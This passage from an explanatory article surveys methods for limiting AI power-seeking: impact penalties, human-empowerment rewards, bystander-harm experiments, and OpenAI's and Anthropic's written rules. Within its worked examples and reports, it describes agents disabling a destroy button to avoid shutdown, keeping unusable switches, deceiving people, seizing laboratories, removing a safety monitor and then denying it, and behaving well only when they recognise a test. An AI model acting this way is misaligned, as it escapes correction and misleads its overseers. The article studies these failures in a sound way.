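The owner might later use control of the drug to make patients work for low wages or support a political party. Those losses would come from decisions the owner made after the agent had finished, so the penalty could include them only if the agent predicted them far enough ahead. A losses-only penalty may also be too strict, because large improvements usually leave somebody worse off. The company that sells the existing treatment would lose money under plan A, and the penalty would count that loss.

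Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, tried several ways of including other people's prospects in an agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task, it receives a bonus that depends on how well others could do from that point. It doesn't need to know exactly who they are or what they want, but it needs a list of possibilities and the probability of each.

In their losses-only version, the bonus uses the lower of a person's prospects at the start and after the task, so help beyond the starting level earns no extra bonus. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent could still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it out. For example, an agent could cure a patient and take her savings if she ended up no worse off overall.

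Another of their versions bases the bonus on whoever would be worst off. In the example, this favors plan A, because the worst-off person can then expect to achieve eight goals instead of five.

### Rewarding the agent for human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further and removes the task reward. Its agent earns reward only for how much power people have. Because people's goals change and are hard to infer, the agent considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, rather than trying to work out what they actually want. A goal here is an event that the person might want to happen.

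The agent first estimates V(h, g), the probability that person h would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The estimate allows for human habits and mistakes, and for what people expect others to do. It also averages over the goals that everyone else might have. The rest of the calculation, with the settings used in the experiment, is:

**X(h) = the sum, over all goals g, of V(h, g)²**

**Power of person h, in bits = log₂ X(h)**

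**Agent's reward at each step = −(the sum, over all people, of 1/X(h))^1.1**

X is roughly the number of goals a person can achieve. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, or one bit of power. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. If the same person had to choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes at 50%, X would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits.

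Because the reward uses 1/X, it rises most when people with little power gain some. Without the exponent, raising a patient from 2 goals to 8 adds 0.375 to the reward, while raising the owner from 8 to 64 adds 0.109. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the agent from making people powerful at one time and weak at another.

The formula also protects what Heitzig and Potham call a person's last binary choice. Reducing someone from two options to one lowers the reward by 0.5. Empowering a second person who already has at least two options can never make up for that, even if their power becomes unlimited. But this guarantee holds only when one person benefits. If three people have two options each, and the agent takes one option from the first and gives the others 64 each, the sum of 1/X falls from 1.5 to about 1.03, so the reward rises. A cure that helped thousands of patients could therefore outweigh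 taking the last binary choice from one of them.

The agent maximizes this reward *softly*, meaning it usually picks the best option but sometimes picks others. This is partly a precaution in case the formula misses some important aspect of power. With the experiment's settings, an agent choosing once between doing nothing, plan A and plan D would pick plan A about 92% of the time and plan D about 8%, which is a high chance for a decision that lasts decades.

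*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a newer version of the theory that makes the concern for weaker people an explicit requirement. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, and adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave it unchanged.

### The key and the door

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small gridworld with a robot and a simulated person. The person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door but can't open the door. The robot doesn't know about the green square and treats every open square as a place the person might want to go.

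In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. It received no reward for the steps themselves, but opening the door let the person reach more squares, which raised the robot's reward.

This demonstrates well that an agent can be useful without a task, but it doesn't test how the formula divides power, because there was only one person in the room. Heitzig and Potham use worked examples for that. If a robot divides a resource between two people, and their power in bits rises in proportion to what they receive, it gives them equal shares. But if power grows fast enough with resources, the robot gives everything to one person. For example, when power equals the square of a person's share, the reward (without the exponent) is −1.5 if one person gets everything, which is higher than the −1.68 for an equal split. The same might happen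 with a company that gains far more from controlling a whole market than from controlling half of it.

### What else the agent has reason to do

Heitzig and Potham list several incentives that people might not want, including one that could lead an agent to gain more power than the people it helps. In their example, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. Drug research could work the same way if the agent understood most of its findings and the doctors understood only a few. AUP would penalize this growth in the agent's abilities, but Heitzig and Potham's formula ignores it.

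The agent may also resist being switched off. In another example, a robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually enables only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. When there is a 0.1% chance at each step that the person will press the destroy button, the robot enables that button only if the person would keep at least about 92% of their power without the robot. If the person would have almost no power without the robot, it disables both buttons. A society that depended on an agent for its medicine would therefore find that agent harder to switch off.

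Deceiving people can also raise the reward. For example, two people might each have to decide whether to cooperate, when each does best by cooperating only if the other won't. With accurate beliefs, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a 75% chance. The formula scores this higher because the result is more equal.

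Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are bad, since the agent causes them only when they increase total human power by its own measure. They suggest an extra penalty to discourage lying about what others will do, and ask independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach. They also worry that an agent could adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and so overestimate how much power people have.

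### Helping the user at a bystander's expense

Most assistants serve one user, not everyone affected by their work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what this does to a bystander. It introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five-square rooms in which a user and a bystander walk to their own goals. An assistant can move boxes that block their paths, and in some rooms it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

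The researchers trained the assistant in two ways. The first taught it to maximize the user's empowerment, meaning how strongly the user's actions determined the user's position three steps later. The second, called goal inference, taught it to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither took the bystander's power into account. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 rooms.

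| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power: maximizing user empowerment | Bystander loses power: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because the bystander kept getting in the user's way. The other assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for the interference and had less reason to stop it.

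The assistant could harm the bystander through ordinary actions or by doing nothing. In one room, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A penalty on the assistant's own power would do little to prevent either harm, because standing still or ignoring a box doesn't make the assistant more powerful.

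These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The rooms are tiny and crowded, and the program that generated them was designed to place the user where boxes could trap them. The percentages also depend on comparing the assistant with a random one, which may free a trapped bystander by accident. Leaving the box alone can therefore count as taking power away, which it wouldn't under AUP's inaction baseline.

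To reduce the harm, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other rooms. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's power. Including the bystander increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 rooms and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight but point out that no weighting is objectively correct. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do, a difficulty Turner avoided by measuring the robot's power instead.

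### Which cure would each approach choose?

The next table adds plan B, in which the agent seizes the laboratories and treats everyone a little sooner, to the example with the owner and two patients. It counts only these three people, not whoever owned the laboratories. It uses the earlier penalties, which apply only to increases in the agent's own power, and assumes that plans A and D give the agent the same small gain. Human power is given in bits, using Heitzig and Potham's measure, and the last row leaves out their exponent.

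| What the designers measure | Plan A: doctors | Plan D: owner | Plan B: agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the agent's gains | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Penalty on any change in human power | 12 | 62 | 12 |
| Penalty on losses of human power | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the owner's power, in bits | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward for the sum of everyone's power, in bits | 9 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Heitzig and Potham's reward | −0.38 | −0.59 | −0.38 |

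The penalty on the agent's gains discourages the takeover but is the same for plans A and D, so the choice between them depends on the task reward, which the owner probably wrote. An agent that maximizes its owner's power chooses plan D. An agent that maximizes the plain sum also chooses D, because the owner gains more bits from controlling the drug than the patients lose by not being sure of getting it.

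Heitzig and Potham's formula scores plan A above plan D, and would do so no matter how much power the owner stood to gain. But because the formula counts human power and ignores the agent's, it scores plan B the same as plan A at any given moment. Plan B delivers the cure sooner, so the agent would slightly prefer to seize the laboratories.

Designers could combine the two, rewarding the agent for human power and penalizing its own gains. In this example, that would favor plan A over both of the others. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on a task like this, and the penalty still wouldn't count a second agent's power. An owner who wants to control the cure also has no reason to give the agent an objective that prevents this, so the pressure to share the cure would have to come from outside.

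## Do AI developers limit power-seeking this way today?

No AI developer appears to have reported training its models with an AUP-style penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use written rules, which their models have to interpret, to try to limit what the models may take or change. OpenAI publishes its rules for the GPT models in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies train their models on these principles.

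### Power as an end and as a means

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or passwords. The model may consider these only as far as they help it follow instructions. This rule alone wouldn't stop Turner's paperclip machine, which seeks power only as a means to the goal people gave it.

Another rule covers power gained as a means to completing a task. Before a complex task, the model and the user need a shared understanding of its scope, which sets what the model may do, how much money or data it may use, and when it has to stop and ask. The model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorize it. It has to stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope also has a time limit,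 after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new one.

In the disease example, AUP's increase-only penalty for acquiring the computing cluster was 0.40, whether or not the hospital approved. OpenAI's rule allows the agent to acquire the cluster if it asks and the hospital agrees. Safety then depends on whoever gives the approval. OpenAI warns that if a model asks for confirmation too often, users may start approving everything out of habit.

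Under a separate rule, the model should minimize side effects and keep its actions proportionate to the task. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Because the rule compares an action with the task, the patients' recovery doesn't count as a side effect of a cure, and nobody has to choose a baseline to get that result. The rule also addresses the robot that goes limp while carrying a box. Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare for being shut down halfway, perhaps by making a backup or writing down how to undo its work.

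OpenAI wants the model to consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but never to act directly on that goal unless someone tells it to. The model therefore shouldn't start an ambitious project such as a drug programme because it has noticed that people are dying, though it may work on one if a hospital asks.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

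A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. The model must also not evade monitoring, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). AUP was meant to produce much the same behavior in the off-switch room.

The revision also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The 2025 version already required sub-agents to work under the same scope as the agent that created them. These rules address the problem of Armstrong's second robot in plain language. Nobody has managed to express in a formula that rolling a boulder towards the button counts too, but a model that understands the word "indirectly" can probably see that it does, though it may not obey the rule.

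Human agency is one of the Spec's five new values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value is closer to Heitzig and Potham's approach than to AUP because it concerns people's power instead of the agent's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes concentrating AI's benefits or control in a few hands. Both statements are broad, so a model would still have to work out how they apply to an owner who wants sole control of a cure.

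OpenAI weakened its rule on controlling side effects by moving it from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this. The change may make little practical difference, since users could already accept side effects when they agreed on a task's scope.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic gives it final authority over its other guidance. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reported that the new version Anthropic published in January requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

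Anthropic's rule prohibits the catastrophe itself, while AUP discourages gaining power, which is a step on the way to it. The rule would cover a pandemic that killed most of humanity even if Claude gained no power from it, a case that an increase-only penalty misses. But the rule is a poor substitute for limits on earlier steps, because an agent could collect a great deal of money and computing power before anyone could say that it had disempowered humanity.

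Semafor compares the constitution to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which would be almost impossible to implement with traditional code because "harm" is so poorly defined. Turner had the same difficulty with "power" and spent years looking for a formula. Anthropic can write "disempower" and rely on Claude's understanding of ordinary language.

The constitution applies to general-use Claude models. Anthropic also has some specialized models that don't fully fit it, so the constitution doesn't fully describe the limits on the company's systems.

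Anthropic wants Claude to work on disease. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a target as many medicines do. This early step in drug design usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude has also helped vaccine experts compare candidates during an Ebola outbreak. Neither example is a cure, but both resemble plan A, in which the AI supplies ideas and people decide what to do with them.

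### Rules and numbers

The next table applies the increase-only penalty and OpenAI's 2025 rules to some of the invented plans for curing a disease.

| What the agent does | Increase-only penalty | OpenAI's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula to doctors who asked for it | 0.01 | Allowed |
| Acquires a computing cluster to find the formula | 0.40 | Allowed with explicit authorization |
| Seizes the laboratories | 1.20 | Prohibited |
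| Gives the formula to a machine it built, which seizes the laboratories | Possibly about 0.01 | Prohibited |

As in the paperclip example, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on power. With λ at 1, giving the formula to doctors scores 0.89 after the penalty, and seizing the laboratories scores −0.20. If the designers raised the reward for seizing the laboratories from 1.0 to anything above 2.09, the agent would seize them. OpenAI's prohibition has no such threshold, because the model isn't supposed to weigh the benefit of a faster cure against the rule.

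Someone can try to argue a model out of following its rules. OpenAI anticipates messages claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model does something, and tells the model not to let such claims change how it interprets higher-level rules. An agent working on a deadly disease would regularly face this argument, and it would often be true. Arguments can't change a penalty formula, although an agent might still find a gap in it.

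Rules also leave borderline cases to the model. Reading a chemistry textbook makes an agent more capable, but hardly anyone would call it acquiring resources. Whether borrowing a colleague's laboratory account counts is less clear. Examples can teach a model where the line is, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. AUP gives every case a number, though the number depends on which auxiliary goals the designers chose.

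### What a model learns from a penalty

Turner's later view, that a reward doesn't specify what an agent wants, is based on how training works. Software scores what the model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Turner compares the reward to a learning rate (the setting that determines how large each adjustment is) that changes with every example. The model doesn't have to want the reward or even know that it exists.

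With λ at 1, a perfect planner maximizing its score would give the formula to the doctors. But a trained model learns from what it has tried, so a penalty that designers put into the reward may never affect it. Suppose a model tends to seize laboratories in one run out of 10,000. There is then about a 90% chance that 1,000 training runs include no seizures, in which case the penalty for seizing laboratories never applies.

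Even a penalty that applies often can train an agent to avoid the wrong thing. An agent that loses reward whenever it buys a computing cluster might learn to avoid gaining power, but it might instead learn to avoid only clusters, or only the kind of situation it met in training. All three earn the same reward during training but lead to different behavior afterwards. Turner said on AXRP that he had become less hopeful about impact penalties partly because they don't address *inner alignment*, which is whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers intended.

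His later view also weakens some of the objections to AUP. Armstrong found the second robot by searching for plans that would keep the penalty low. A model that never learned to minimize the penalty has no reason to search for such plans, although training could still reinforce one it found by chance. Designers could instead have software calculate the adjusted reward of each plan the agent proposes and choose the plan with the highest score. The agent then wouldn't need to learn any aversion to power, but Armstrong's objection would apply in full because the software would be maximizing the formula.

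Written rules also depend on training. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values in it. A week before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use. Agents at both companies have also gone beyond their test environments.

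Examples like these show what can go wrong but not how often it does. To estimate a rate, researchers need tests in which the model behaves as it would in real work. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests would show a rate of only 1%. The revised Model Spec tries to prevent this with a root-level rule telling the model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz wondered why the rule mentions only side effects, since intended effects should count as real too. The rule helps only if the model follows it in both tests and real work.

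### A limit that each firm can loosen

Even if the penalty worked perfectly, Turner's worry that competing firms would allow too much impact would remain. He compared the limit to a knob that each firm has a reason to turn a little further. He called the problem a *unilateralist's curse*, where many people decide independently and the least cautious one can determine the result for everybody. If 10 firms each independently had a 5% chance of setting the limit dangerously loose, the chance that at least one did would be 40%. With 20 firms, it would be 64%.

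The disease example has only two plans, so lowering λ changes nothing until the agent seizes the laboratories. Real agents would have many plans in between, such as renting a larger cluster, keeping it afterwards or buying a laboratory. Each might bring the cure slightly sooner. A firm that loosened the limit a little would probably see faster results and no disaster, which would make loosening it further look safe too.

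A firm could also drop the penalty to save money. In SafeLife, about a fifth of the agent's training steps went into preparing the penalty before work on the task began. Starting with a strict penalty and gradually relaxing it takes more training time, and a less patient rival could skip that step.

OpenAI relies on a similar competitive pressure for a different purpose. In its 2025 Model Spec, it says it gives companies that build products on its models broad latitude because it expects those that restrict their users too much to be less competitive. That is a sensible reason not to worry about a recipe app that refuses to discuss sports, but customers might see a limit on an agent's power as just another restriction, and competition would then work against safety. Users can also now override the rule on side effects, which gives each customer a little direct control over the agent's limits.

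A penalty doesn't always make an agent worse at its job. In two of the SafeLife tasks, AUP agents earned more task reward than agents without a penalty. If that were typical, developers would have a competitive reason to use the penalty. But SafeLife offered little opportunity to gain power, so these results aren't good evidence about tasks where extra power helps, let alone goals that require power by definition.

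Customers also have reasons to want a careful agent. A company whose agent deletes the wrong files has to deal with the damage, so it may pay more for an agent that doesn't. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce ordinary side effects. They have less commercial reason to limit an agent's power, because much of the harm from an agent that gained too much power would fall on people who never bought it.

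A limit that applied to every firm would remove the advantage of loosening it. But regulators would struggle to compare λ between firms, because its meaning depends on each firm's task reward and auxiliary goals. Outsiders can compare published rules more easily, though they would still have to test whether the models follow them.

Turner wasn't especially excited about using impact penalties to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research more for clearing up confusion about power. For example, he argues that chimpanzees don't pursue their goals optimally, so their behavior is little evidence of what the best policy for a goal would be. This is his answer to people who sometimes argue that intelligent systems won't try to take over because chimpanzees don't. Developers could also use the same concepts to check their written rules, by estimating an agent's attainable utilities before and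 after a long task to see whether it became much more powerful while obeying every rule.
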